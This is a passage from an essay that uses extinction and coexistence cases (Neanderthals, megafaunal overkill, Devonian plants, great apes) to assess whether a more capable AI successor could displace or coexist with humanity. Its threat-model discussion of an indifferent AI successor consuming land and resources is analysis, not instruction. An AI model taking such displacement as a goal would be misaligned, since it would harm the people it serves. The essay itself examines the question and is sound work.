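The most recent simulations combine climate with the arrival of *H. sapiens*. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a study of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago in which at least 82% of runs ended with no Neanderthals. Climate rarely wiped them out unless the incoming *H. sapiens* population grew large. A bad climate may therefore have determined where and when particular groups died, while the newcomers prevented Neanderthals from returning as they had after earlier cold periods.

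### How small a difference would have been enough

A population does not need to suffer a catastrophe to disappear within a few thousand years. Suppose there were 10,000 Neanderthals and each generation was slightly smaller than the one before. If the population shrinks by a fraction *d* per generation, its size after *g* generations is:

10,000 × (1 − d)^g

The table shows how long it takes to fall to one person, with generations of 29 years.

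| Decline per generation | Net loss per 1,000 people each year | Time to fall from 10,000 to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 26,600 years |
| 2% | 0.7 | 13,200 years |
| 5% | 1.8 | 5,200 years |
| 10% | 3.6 | 2,500 years |

A decline of 5% per generation fits the overlap in Europe as a whole, and 10% fits the shorter regional overlap. In a band of 50 people, a 5% decline means one more death than birth about every 11 years. Its members would hardly notice this, and archaeologists could not detect it from tools or bones. A real population would probably vanish sooner than the table shows, because chance and Allee effects become more dangerous as numbers fall.

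*Living on the edge* used a more detailed population model and found Neanderthals even more vulnerable. In that model, a drop of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children led to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a drop of 0.4% led to extinction in 10,000 years. The table suggests longer times for losses of that size, so these results depend on the model's other assumptions.

The same study is evidence against disease or violence as the sole cause. If diseases from *H. sapiens* had lowered infant survival by 10% everywhere, Neanderthals would have disappeared much faster than they did. They also lived so far apart that an epidemic or a series of killings would probably have wiped out only local groups. Disease could still have contributed to a slow decline.

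A more capable competitor could have displaced the Neanderthals even though no gap in ability is obvious. But their extinction doesn't prove that such a gap existed, since isolation or repeated migration could have produced a similar decline. The more plausible accounts all involve the arrival of *H. sapiens*. Neanderthals would very likely have lasted longer without that arrival, but it is much less clear that *H. sapiens* had any advantage besides larger numbers.

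### Whether absorption counts as coexistence

Neanderthals contributed about 2–3% of the ancestry of people whose recent ancestors lived outside Africa, so some researchers think *H. sapiens* absorbed the Neanderthals. ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes an earlier model in which Neanderthals adapted to harsh conditions but gradually merged into a more numerous population.

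Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, worked out how quickly this could happen. Small groups of *H. sapiens* repeatedly join a Neanderthal tribe and have children with its members. If each wave makes up a fraction χ of the breeding population, the share of gene variants that are still Neanderthal after *j* waves is:

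(1 − χ)^j

If newcomers make up 5% of a Neanderthal tribe once a century, the Neanderthal share of its genes falls to 36% after 2,000 years, 8% after 5,000 years and 0.6% after 10,000 years. This happens even if neither population has an advantage. Amadei and colleagues conclude that waves of 0.8% to 8% could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

That is longer than the overlap now established for Europe, although contact in the Levant began much earlier. The genetic evidence is a bigger problem. If dilution had been the main cause, late Neanderthals should have had a lot of *H. sapiens* ancestry. The late Neanderthal from Vindija had only about 2%, less than a much older one from the Altai. Amadei and colleagues reply that people we can still recognise as Neanderthals at that date must have come from unusually isolated groups. That may be so, but it makes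 the model difficult to test, because researchers have not found the remains of any heavily mixed tribes. Some displacement is also built into the model, because its equations keep the size of each tribe constant, so every newcomer takes a resident's place.

The timing of interbreeding is also evidence against the idea that most Neanderthals were absorbed into *H. sapiens* populations. Nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in living people comes from mixing that ended by about 43,500 years ago, and Neanderthals survived for several thousand years after that. Some mixing happened later, since the *H. sapiens* individual from Oase had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous 10 to 20 generations, but that person's population left few or no descendants. The last Neanderthals of western Europe therefore seem to have contributed almost no DNA to people alive today.

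Even complete absorption would not be coexistence as defined here, because only one population would persist. Surviving genes are a poor measure of coexistence. More than six billion living people have mostly non-African ancestry, and at 2% each they carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 120 million Neanderthals would have. That is more than a thousand times the highest estimate of the Neanderthal population, yet no Neanderthal community exists. Five large regions of the human genome, however, contain almost no Neanderthal DNA, probably because natural selection removed it within about 80 generations of the interbreeding.

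Absorption is still different from extermination. The absorbed Neanderthals may have lived full lives and raised children, and someone who cares mainly about individuals could regard that as a tolerable end. Someone could make a similar argument about machines that preserved human knowledge after humanity was gone, but humans would still be extinct even though part of their culture survived.

### Denisovans and the island hominins

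*H. sapiens* also interbred with the Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals who lived in Asia. Every population with Denisovan ancestry also has Neanderthal ancestry from the shared period of mixing, so Sümer and colleagues infer that *H. sapiens* mixed with Denisovans later, after about 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. Few Denisovan remains have reliable dates, so nobody knows how long Denisovans survived alongside *H. sapiens*.

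Even less is known about two small-bodied species that lived on islands in South-East Asia. The youngest bones of *Homo floresiensis*, from Flores in Indonesia, are about 60,000 years old, and the youngest tools attributed to it are about 50,000 years old. *Homo luzonensis*, from Luzon in the Philippines, is known from a few teeth and bones that are at least 50,000 years old. *H. sapiens* was spreading through the region around that time and could have displaced both species, but they could also have died out before it arrived on their islands. Researchers can't tell which happened without better dates.

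## Hunting by people and the loss of large animals

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* probably competed for some of the same food. As *H. sapiens* spread across the world, it also met thousands of species less similar to it, and over roughly the last 50,000 years many of the largest ones died out. Palaeontologists call large animals megafauna, usually meaning species weighing more than about 45 kilograms. Researchers have argued for over 200 years about whether people or changes in climate caused the losses.

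### The pattern of extinctions

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024) that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived. The survivors include three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial were among those that died out. Very few mammal species weighing between one and nine kilograms died out in the same period. No other wave of extinctions in the last 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

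The table takes its count of large-mammal genera from *Late Pleistocene Megafaunal Extinctions* and its dates for the losses from Svenning and colleagues. The dates of human arrival in Australia and the Americas are approximate, and archaeologists still dispute them.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Arrival of *H. sapiens* | Main period of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 of 49 (14%) | Evolved there | Spread over a long period |
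| Europe | 15 of 24 (63%) | More than 45,000 years ago | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago (all of Eurasia) |
| North America | 33 of 45 (73%) | By about 16,000 years ago | Began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and ended 7,000 to 5,000 years ago (both Americas) |
| South America | 46 of 58 (79%) | By about 16,000 years ago | As for North America |
| Australia | 19 of 22 (86%) | 65,000 to 50,000 years ago | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago (with New Guinea) |

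Most islands lost their large animals later, including the Antilles about 4,000 years ago, Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

Most of the large species that survived also became rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) estimates the past numbers of 139 living species from their genomes. More than 90% declined sharply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the largest species declined most.

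### Prey, not competitors

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* describes the lost animals as direct or indirect competitors of humans, but most of them were not. Mammoths and ground sloths ate grass, leaves and twigs, which people cannot live on, so they had little niche overlap with people. This did not protect them, because people killed them for food.

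Large predators are a partial exception. Sabre-toothed cats and dire wolves hunted some of the same animals as people, so competition may have contributed to their extinction. But Svenning and colleagues note that wear on the teeth of extinct predators shows no sign that they were short of food as they neared extinction.

### How light hunting can cause extinction

Large animals breed slowly. An elephant is pregnant for nearly two years and usually has one calf at a time, so even in good conditions an elephant population grows by only a few per cent a year.

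Suppose that a population of one million large animals can grow by 4% a year, but hunters kill 6% of it each year. It then shrinks by 2% a year, and its size after *t* years is:

1,000,000 × 0.98^t

About 133,000 animals remain after 100 years, and about two after 650. The hunting needn't look excessive at any point. People living near 500 of these animals would kill 30 in the first year, only ten more than the herd could replace.

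This example is generous to the herd, because real populations grow more slowly when they are crowded. In the usual model, growth slows steadily and stops when the population reaches the largest size its habitat can support. If *r* is the fastest rate at which a species can grow and hunters kill a share *m* of it each year, its population levels off at this fraction of its natural size:

1 − m/r

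If hunters kill 6% of each species every year, a species that can grow by 50% a year keeps 88% of its natural numbers, one that can grow by 14% keeps 57%, and one that can grow by only 4% dies out. Hunters could therefore kill the same share of every species and eliminate only the slowest breeders. This would explain why the extinctions fell mostly on large animals, even if hunters had no preference for them.

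Like the brown tree snake on Guam, people could switch to other food when one kind of prey became rare, so their own numbers did not have to fall with it. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated hunters of this kind with two equations:

People: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + 0.01Hₜ(1 − Hₜ/10,000)

Animals: Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + 0.14Aₜ(1 − Aₜ/100,000) − 0.75Hₜ

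Hₜ is the number of people in year *t*, starting at 100, and Aₜ is the number of animals, starting at 100,000. The human population can grow by up to 1% a year and the animal population by up to 14%, about the rate we would expect of a 700-kilogram plant-eater such as an extinct North American camel. Each person kills three animals every four years. The equation for people does not include the number of animals, so the human population keeps growing however rare the animals become.

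The herd can replace at most 3,500 animals a year, when it is at half its full size. About 4,700 people kill that many each year, and the human population reaches that size after about 450 years. The last animal dies 514 years after people arrive, so most of the collapse happens near the end. If the human population grows by up to 3.5% a year instead, extinction takes 170 years.

When Surovell varied the starting assumptions at random, 99.1% of 10,000 simulations ended in extinction. The simulation assumes extinction by hunting to work out what evidence it would leave, so this result doesn't show that hunting caused the real extinctions. Each simulated person also keeps killing at the same rate when hardly any animals are left, though real hunters would have trouble finding the last ones.

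### Alroy's simulation of North America

In 2001 the palaeobiologist John Alroy tested a more detailed model against actual extinctions. It simulated people spreading across North America and hunting 41 species of large plant-eaters, 30 of which are now extinct. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that the model correctly predicted the fate of 32 of the 41, even though Alroy assumed that the human population grew slowly and people hunted little.

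The model's success rate of 78% is only slightly better than the 73% that someone would get by guessing that all 41 species died out, since 30 of them did. Critics also objected that such models depend heavily on their assumptions, such as how wary the animals were. A harder test would be to reproduce, with one model, both the survival of most large animals in Africa and the loss of nearly all of them in Australia, where the human population may have been small. Alroy's model is good evidence that modest hunting could have caused the extinctions, but weak evidence that hunting actually caused them.

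Alroy also said, in a UC Santa Barbara news release, that the extinctions took about 1,000 years, so people noticed only when it was too late. That is a guess about what people knew. A population that fell steadily from a million to one over 1,000 years would shrink by about a third every 30 years, which an experienced hunter might well notice. But a group that noticed and stopped hunting would have saved the animals only if its neighbours stopped too.

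### What early Americans ate

The case that hunting caused the loss of large animals is stronger if people often ate the animals that disappeared and could live on other food afterwards. Recent research supports both points for the Americas.

*Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (Chatters, Potter and colleagues, 2024) analysed chemical traces of diet in the bones of an 18-month-old child, the only known individual from the Clovis culture, which was widespread in North America about 13,000 years ago. Since the child was still nursing, the traces also reflected the mother's diet. Mammoth was the largest source of protein, followed by elk and by bison or camel, and small mammals contributed almost nothing. This is direct evidence of what Clovis people ate, but it comes from only one mother and child.

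Prates, Medina and Perez (2025), in *Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America*, examined animal bones from 20 archaeological sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, dating from 13,000 to 11,600 years ago. At 15 of them, more than 80% of the bones came from large animals, according to Archaeology's *What Happened to South America’s Megafauna?* The extinct species included giant sloths, giant armadillos and horses. Guanacos, which are relatives of the camel, and deer became regular food only after the larger animals had gone.

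A study published in July 2026 extends this evidence to both continents. McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* (2026) reports that the team examined 50 archaeological sites and found that people from Alaska to South America concentrated on the largest animals available. People arrived and lived alongside these animals for a time before the animals died out, and this sequence happened later the further south people went. In University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, Ben Potter, one of the researchers, calls this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major cause of the extinctions and that climate change made its effects worse.

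These findings complicate the idea of prey switching. If people ate mostly large animals until those were gone, small animals did not keep the hunters fed during most of the decline. But hunters could still have eliminated one large species at a time, living mainly on the common ones and killing rare ones whenever they met them. According to Nautilus (2026), the researchers also conclude that people broadened their diet once the large animals had disappeared. People had a reason to want the mammoths and ground sloths to last because they relied heavily on them, but they still overhunted these animals and survived their loss.

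### The case for climate change

The main objections to the hunting explanation concern North America, where people arrived while the ice age was ending. Meltzer (2020), in *Overkill, glacial history, and the extinction of North America's Ice Age megafauna*, points out that archaeologists have found little direct evidence that people killed most of the lost species. Other species died out at about that time, and many of the survivors changed considerably. Meltzer takes this as a sign that the changing climate disrupted whole ecosystems.

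Sites with evidence of hunting are rare. *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research* reports that only 15 to 26 sites link people to extinct large mammals in North America, involving just five of the 37 lost genera. One possible explanation is that fossils of many of these animals are rare everywhere. According to the University of Utah's *Pleistocene Megafaunal Extinctions in North America*, researchers found that large mammals appear at archaeological sites about as often as expected from their overall abundance as fossils. This could explain why some hunted species are missing from these sites, but it doesn't show that people hunted them. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for the hunting explanation in Australia, which lost the largest share of its genera and has no known kill sites.

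Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, compared radiocarbon dates for 521 large animals with 938 dates from archaeological sites. If growing human populations had wiped out the animals, there should be fewer dated animals in periods with more evidence of people. They found no such relationship in the period from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago. The number of animals fell as temperatures fell, particularly around the start of the Younger Dryas, a cold period, about 12,900 years ago.

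This result is hard to interpret because it depends on the statistical method. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel 2018) had used the same collection of dates and linked some declines to hunting and others to climate. Stewart and colleagues used a newer method that handles uncertainty in the dates better. Pelton and colleagues (2022) objected that no accurate measure of population exists for this period, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied. If the objection is right, these dates cannot settle the question.

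Stewart and colleagues also list ways people could have caused extinctions without the two sets of dates matching. For example, a few hunters might have killed the large plant-eaters that kept the landscape open for other species, or divided herds into groups too small to survive.

Other evidence suggests that the decline began before the cold period. Some fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, so the amount of their spores in lake mud shows roughly how many of these animals lived nearby. Svenning and colleagues cite several North American records in which the spores declined between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago. Mastodons, relatives of the elephant, started breeding at younger ages during their last 1,000 years. Hungry animals usually mature later, so this suggests they were not short of food.

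### Missing fossils and early people

Another objection is that the last known fossils of some animals are older than the first evidence of people. In Surovell's simulation, this often happens even when people kill every animal. People are rarest just after they arrive, so archaeologists are likely to miss the earliest sites. The animals stay fairly common until shortly before they die out, so fossils from near the end are easier to find.

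Surovell drew 30 random dates for people and 30 for animals from the simulated record, and repeated this 1,000 times. The oldest archaeological site was typically 486 years younger than the true arrival date, while the youngest animal fossil was only 58 years older than the extinction. In an illustrative set of 30 runs, the two sets of dates overlapped in about 43%. In the rest, the animals seemed to have died out before people arrived, although people and animals had lived together for more than five centuries.

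Missing fossils could also make a sudden wave of extinctions look gradual. Sixteen of the North American genera have reliable last dates between 13,800 and 11,400 years ago, and 19 others have no fossils from that period. Faith and Surovell (2009), in *Synchronous extinction of North America's Pleistocene mammals*, calculated that incomplete sampling could explain all 19 absences, so all 35 genera may have died out together.

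However, sampling error of a few centuries cannot explain every conflict between the dates. *Anthropic cut marks in extinct megafauna bones from the Pampean region (Argentina)* describes evidence that people butchered large animals in Argentina during the coldest part of the last ice age, a period that ended about 19,000 years ago. If that is right, people lived alongside these animals for thousands of years before most of them disappeared. Svenning and colleagues also reject the older idea that hunters spread through the Americas and wiped out all the large animals within a few centuries.

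Hunting could still have caused a slow extinction if people were few at first. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* (Prates and Perez, 2021) links the South American losses to human population growth and the spread of a new type of stone spear point. In that case, people and large animals coexisted for a long time, until people became more numerous and better armed.

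### Earlier warm periods and the moa

Supporters of the hunting explanation often ask why these animals survived earlier shifts from ice age to warm climate and died out only when people were present. Meltzer replies that they are assuming, without proof, that the earlier shifts were like the last one and that the same genera lived through several of them unchanged.

Svenning and colleagues answer the first point well. Several earlier ice ages had larger ice sheets or more severe cooling, and abrupt temperature swings had been common in ice ages for at least 1.5 million years. The second point is harder to answer for every North American genus. Elephants and their relatives lived on the continent for about 16 million years, but the fossil record is not detailed enough to follow each lost genus through every change in climate.

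Evidence from other places makes this gap less important. Most of the lost species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and Australia's large animals declined when the climate was not changing unusually. On the Caribbean islands, the last ground sloths died out thousands of years after most of their mainland relatives. A worldwide change in climate could not easily have spared the islands for so long, but people reached them later.

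New Zealand provides the clearest case. Moa were flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than 200 kilograms. They had survived the ice ages there without human hunters. Polynesian settlers arrived around the thirteenth century, and the moa were extinct by about 600 years ago. Surovell's comparison of extinct animals includes 644 radiocarbon dates for moa. The number of dates rises to a peak and then drops steeply, as expected after a rapid collapse. The moa had already survived larger climate changes than any at that time. Settlers also burned forest and brought dogs and rats, so hunting was probably not the only pressure.

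Global comparisons also favour a human cause. Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning (2023), in *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion*, conclude that *H. sapiens* had an overriding effect. Bergman and colleagues concluded the same about the declines among surviving species. Svenning worked on both studies and the 2024 review, so the three are not fully independent, but the review cites global analyses by other teams that also found climate had a smaller effect than people.

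*Expanding the Zooarchaeology by Mass Spectrometry reference library for North American mammals*, published in 2026, describes the causes of the North American losses as "fiercely debated". Climate change may well have determined when some species there disappeared, or made them easier to hunt to extinction. But it does not explain why large animals died out on so many continents and islands at such different times, usually after people had arrived.

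### Why more large animals survived in Africa

Africa is the main exception, and supporters of coexistence often cite it. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside hominins and had time to adapt as hunting gradually became more dangerous. Hominins were butchering elephants in Africa long before *H. sapiens* evolved, as Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026) report in *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)*. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such history when they first met skilled human hunters.

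If long experience of hominins protected animals, species that survived elsewhere should often have had some of it too, and this is partly true. *Pleistocene extinctions* notes that most of the large mammals that survived in the Americas descended from Asian ancestors that had evolved alongside human hunters. Pronghorns are an exception, but they are the fastest land mammals after the cheetah. Alroy adds that moose, elk and bison had wide ranges and could move north into Canada as the ice melted.

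Other cases fit less well. Bison also lived in North America without human hunters for a long time, yet they survived. Mammoths died out even though they had lived near hominins in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years. Wild horses disappeared from North America but survived in Eurasia, while muskoxen disappeared from Eurasia but survived in North America. Both have done well since people reintroduced them to the continents where they had died out, so their habitats there had not disappeared permanently. Survival must have depended partly on local conditions, such as how many people lived nearby, as well as on inherited defences.

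Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable animals much earlier. Its sabre-toothed cats died out more than 700,000 years ago, its very large plant-eaters began declining even earlier, and its largest tortoises disappeared before those of other continents. A count that starts 50,000 years ago leaves out these losses and includes mainly animals that had already survived alongside hominins. Researchers disagree about whether early hominins or climate change caused the earlier extinctions.

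Diseases and parasites may also have kept human numbers lower in Africa, because they had evolved alongside hominins there. Forests and other places that were hard for people to reach could have protected some animals. Researchers have not established how much either factor mattered, or exactly which adaptations made African animals safer. Modern hunting tends to favour animals that are smaller and breed earlier, so caution around people may not have been the only adaptation that helped.

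Africa's history also counts against the premise that greater capability does not change how species coexist. Earlier hominins hunted large animals in Africa and Eurasia for more than a million years without causing losses as great as the later ones. The widespread extinctions came with *H. sapiens*, as people became more numerous and better at hunting. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* takes the survival of Africa's large animals as a sign that people could adapt to AI in a similar way. However, those animals adapted over many thousands of generations, while hominin hunting improved slowly. People could do the same only if AI's abilities grew slowly enough.

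## Extinction through changes to land and environment

A population can also die out because another one changes its surroundings, even if the two never meet. By contrast, hunters have to find their prey, and competitors have to need the same things.

### Why losing part of a habitat can be enough

A species can disappear well before the last of its habitat does. A model that the ecologist Richard Levins introduced in 1969, and that later ecologists applied to habitat loss, shows why. It treats a landscape as many separate patches. Now and then the species dies out in one patch, and animals from another patch resettle it. If *h* is the share of patches that are still habitable and *p* is the share where the species lives, then:

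dp/dt = cp(h − p) − ep

Here *c* measures how readily animals settle empty patches, and *e* is the rate at which local populations die out. The two processes balance when:

p = h − e/c

Suppose e/c is 0.3. In an untouched landscape, the species lives in 70% of the patches. If people clear half of the patches, it lives in only 20% of the original patches. If they clear 70%, it dies out, although 30% of its habitat remains, because animals no longer resettle patches fast enough to make up for local losses. The model assumes that animals can reach every patch equally easily, so the threshold would differ in a real forest.

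### Land plants and the Late Devonian extinction

About 372 million years ago, a mass extinction in the Late Devonian eliminated roughly 80% of marine animal life. Richards and colleagues cite it as a case of plants wiping out more intelligent species by changing the atmosphere. In the leading version of this hypothesis, which Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, defend, much of the damage travelled through rivers:

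1. Plants with larger roots, including early trees, spread across the continents.
2. Their roots broke up rock and sped up its chemical breakdown, which released nutrients such as phosphorus.
3. Rivers carried the nutrients to the sea, where algae multiplied.
4. The algae died and decayed, which used up oxygen in the water, and marine animals suffocated.
5. Sediment buried some of the dead algae before they could decay. This locked away carbon, so carbon dioxide in the atmosphere fell and the climate cooled.

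Researchers had little direct evidence for the phosphorus until recently. *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change* (Dodd, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of phosphate trapped in ancient limestone, including Late Devonian rock from Australia, China and Nevada. At all three sites, phosphorus rose to a peak just before the second of the two main waves of extinction. Uranium in the rocks indicates that oxygen-starved water spread as phosphorus increased. Tropical reefs suffered some of the worst losses.

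The match is imperfect. Phosphorus peaked again after the second wave, but no further extinction followed. Dodd and colleagues suggest that this peak delayed the recovery. Their computer model also produced enough cooling only in runs where the sea's carbon chemistry changed several times more than the rocks indicate. They think the model may understate how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide.

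The weakest part of the hypothesis is its first step, because volcanic eruptions could also have sent phosphorus into the sea. Algeo and Shen favour plants because large eruptions usually warm the climate over the long term, whereas the Late Devonian climate cooled. They acknowledge that no clear fossil evidence shows an important new group of plants appearing immediately before the extinction, but argue that such a group could have evolved in a little-studied region. That is reasonable given how patchy plant fossils are, but it makes the timing hard to test. Plants and volcanoes may both have contributed.

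If plants were a main cause, they killed animals that they did not eat and whose niches barely overlapped with theirs. In that case, living apart from another lineage does not always protect a species, because reef animals would have been harmed by the plants' by-products even without contact. Algeo and Shen put modern warming in the same class of biological causes as the Devonian plants, although people release carbon and the plants led to its burial.

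### What people have done to land and wild mammals

*Circling the drain* (2022) reports that people have altered 70% of the land surface that plants could occupy, and estimates that the total mass of land vegetation has fallen by about half since farming began some 11,000 years ago. Raising animals takes up much of the altered land. According to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* (2020), livestock occupy 26% of the world's land, and farmers use a third of all arable land to grow animal feed.

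Biologists can measure the effect on other mammals by estimating biomass, the combined weight of all the animals in a group. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans about 390 million. Wild marine mammals weigh about 40 million tonnes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 million. Wild land mammals weigh only about 20 million tonnes, about a thirtieth as much as livestock.

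*Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen 70% since 1850, from about 200 million tonnes to about 60 million. The combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1.1 billion tonnes. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

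Changes to land explain only part of this fall. Marine mammals account for about 90 of the 140 million tonnes lost, and industrial hunting caused most of that loss. Land mammals account for the other 50 million tonnes or so, and hunting contributed to that loss too. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 120 million tonnes for wild land mammals 100,000 years ago, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* describes estimates from before human influence as very uncertain.

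Farming also created competition where there had been little. Cattle and sheep eat the same grass as wild grazing animals, and people fence land for the livestock and kill their predators. A successor can therefore compete with a population through what it breeds or builds, even if it does not need that population's food.

Most species still survive. *Circling the drain* counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the last 520 years. Measured by number of species, people and other animals mostly coexist, even though the total biomass of wild animals has collapsed. The species count probably understates the damage, because it misses undiscovered species and those that will die out because of past habitat loss.

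### The great apes

The great apes are humans' closest living relatives, and like Neanderthals they are intelligent and slow to breed. Seven species survive besides humans: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, two gorillas and three orangutans. A 2018 status report written for CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, noted that the Red List classed all seven as endangered or critically endangered. Of the 14 subspecies, only the mountain gorilla was not declining, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018*.

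Chimpanzees and western gorillas probably still number in the hundreds of thousands each. Hunting and disease, including Ebola, have killed many of them. Researchers have surveyed only 30% of the bonobo's historic range, so the total population is unknown, but State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* gives a minimum of 15,000 to 20,000. Orangutans have lost much of their forest to farms and plantations. Bornean orangutans number in the tens of thousands, or perhaps 100,000, and Sumatran orangutans about 14,000. Fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans are left, all in one small area of Sumatra.

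Grauer's gorilla, one of two subspecies of eastern gorilla, has declined by about 60% in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). It lives only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The other subspecies, the mountain gorilla, lives in two areas of forest where the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and its population has increased. Eastern gorillas face mining, expanding farms, armed conflict and disease.

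Human activity seems to affect ape numbers more than the amount of forest does. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance* reports that roads, human population density and national income predicted the numbers of gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos across Africa better than forest cover did. This doesn't separate habitat loss from hunting, since roads bring both loggers and hunters, but it does mean that a forest can look intact on a map and still have lost most of its apes.

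### How mountain gorillas recovered

In the 1980s there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas. The last published total is 1,063, with 604 in the Virunga Mountains and 459 in and around Bwindi, according to Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population*. In October 2026, Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* quoted a Ugandan official as saying that early results from a new census show a further increase.

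Senckenberg attributes the recovery to decades of managed parks, law enforcement, veterinary care, cooperation between the three countries and work with local communities. Communities near the parks in Uganda also receive a share of gorilla tourism revenue, which gives them a reason to tolerate the animals. The comparison with Grauer's gorilla suggests that protection made the difference, but war could also explain it, because the Congo has been affected much more than Rwanda or Uganda. Stronger evidence comes from a few places within the Congo, including two community-managed areas, where Grauer's gorillas have stayed fairly stable for 20 years despite the conflict.

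The recovery required continuous work, and some people were harmed in the process. Armed groups have killed many of Virunga's rangers. When Uganda created its gorilla parks in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in those forests. Tourism pays for much of the protection but exposes gorillas to human diseases, which the Ugandan official called one of their biggest threats. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that an assessment found gaps in the parks' enforcement of visitor rules. It drew on 250 respondents in Uganda and Rwanda, including tourists, tour operators, park managers and people living near the parks.

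Recovery is also much slower than decline. Mountain gorillas increased from 620 to 1,063 over about 30 years, a little under 2% a year, whereas Grauer's gorillas declined by 60% in 20 years, about 4.5% a year. At the mountain gorillas' growth rate, Grauer's gorillas would need about 50 years to recover from that loss.

### Survival, lost range and lost control

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) now assesses a species' recovery separately from its risk of extinction. In 2018 it moved the mountain gorilla from critically endangered to endangered on its Red List, which classifies species by extinction risk. Its newer Green Status estimates how close a species is to living in healthy numbers across its historical range and playing its usual part in the ecosystem. On that scale, mountain gorillas score 25% and Grauer's gorillas 15%.

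A population can therefore become safer from extinction without recovering most of what it lost. Mountain gorillas live in two forests surrounded by farmland, and their numbers cannot keep growing unless they get more land. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Journal 71* (2025) includes an article on how many gorillas the Virunga forests can hold.

Neither index measures who controls the gorillas' future. Even a population that scored 100% would still depend on people, who decide where the parks end, how many tourists visit and whether a sick gorilla gets treatment. If that protection stopped, recent gains could quickly disappear, according to Senckenberg.

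### When indifference is safe

In the argument from how conflicts settle, indifference counts as a peaceful outcome. Some species do live safely alongside people who never think about them, mostly where people have little to gain. Apes lose that safety when a company finds minerals or good farmland under their forest. *Status of Apes*, a State of the Apes chapter on how industrial projects affect apes, links the pressure on their habitat to a growing human population and growing demand for land and natural resources. Many of the people behind that demand live far away and wish apes no harm.

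Avoidance has the same limit, because the more a stronger party can do with a place, the more it gives up by leaving the place alone. A swimmer loses almost nothing by avoiding a jellyfish, but a farmer who leaves a forest standing gives up the crops that could have grown there.

Greater ability can also reduce the need for land. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites a projection that growing meat from cells instead of raising animals could free up to 99% of the land that meat production now uses. That would help wildlife a great deal if people left the land alone, but an indifferent owner would have no particular reason to do so and might use it for something else.

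Indifference therefore protects a population only where the stronger party's projects do not reach it. The Devonian seas suggest that by-products such as nutrients and gases must not reach it either, and the habitat model suggests that leaving some land untouched may not be enough. People are harder to eliminate this way than gorillas because they live on every continent, grow their own food and can move or adapt. But they also need a great deal of farmland, clean water and a tolerable climate. An indifferent successor would be safe for them only while its mines, power plants and data centres left enough of all three.

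## When the weaker partner gains: mutualism and domestication

A successor that benefits from another population has a reason to keep it alive, while an indifferent one spares it only by accident. Mutualism is therefore the strongest evidence for the coexistence argument. Some mutualisms have lasted hundreds of millions of years, and several species that people found useful are now far more numerous than their wild relatives.

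### How mutualism stays stable

Helping a partner usually takes resources, so natural selection can favour individuals that accept help and give less in return. Joel Sachs and colleagues reviewed how cooperation can evolve despite this problem in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2004). Four of the mechanisms they describe are especially relevant here.

Some benefits are by-products of what an animal does for itself. Birds in a mixed flock watch for hawks to protect themselves, and their alarms also protect the birds around them. A bird that stopped watching to save effort would put itself in danger.

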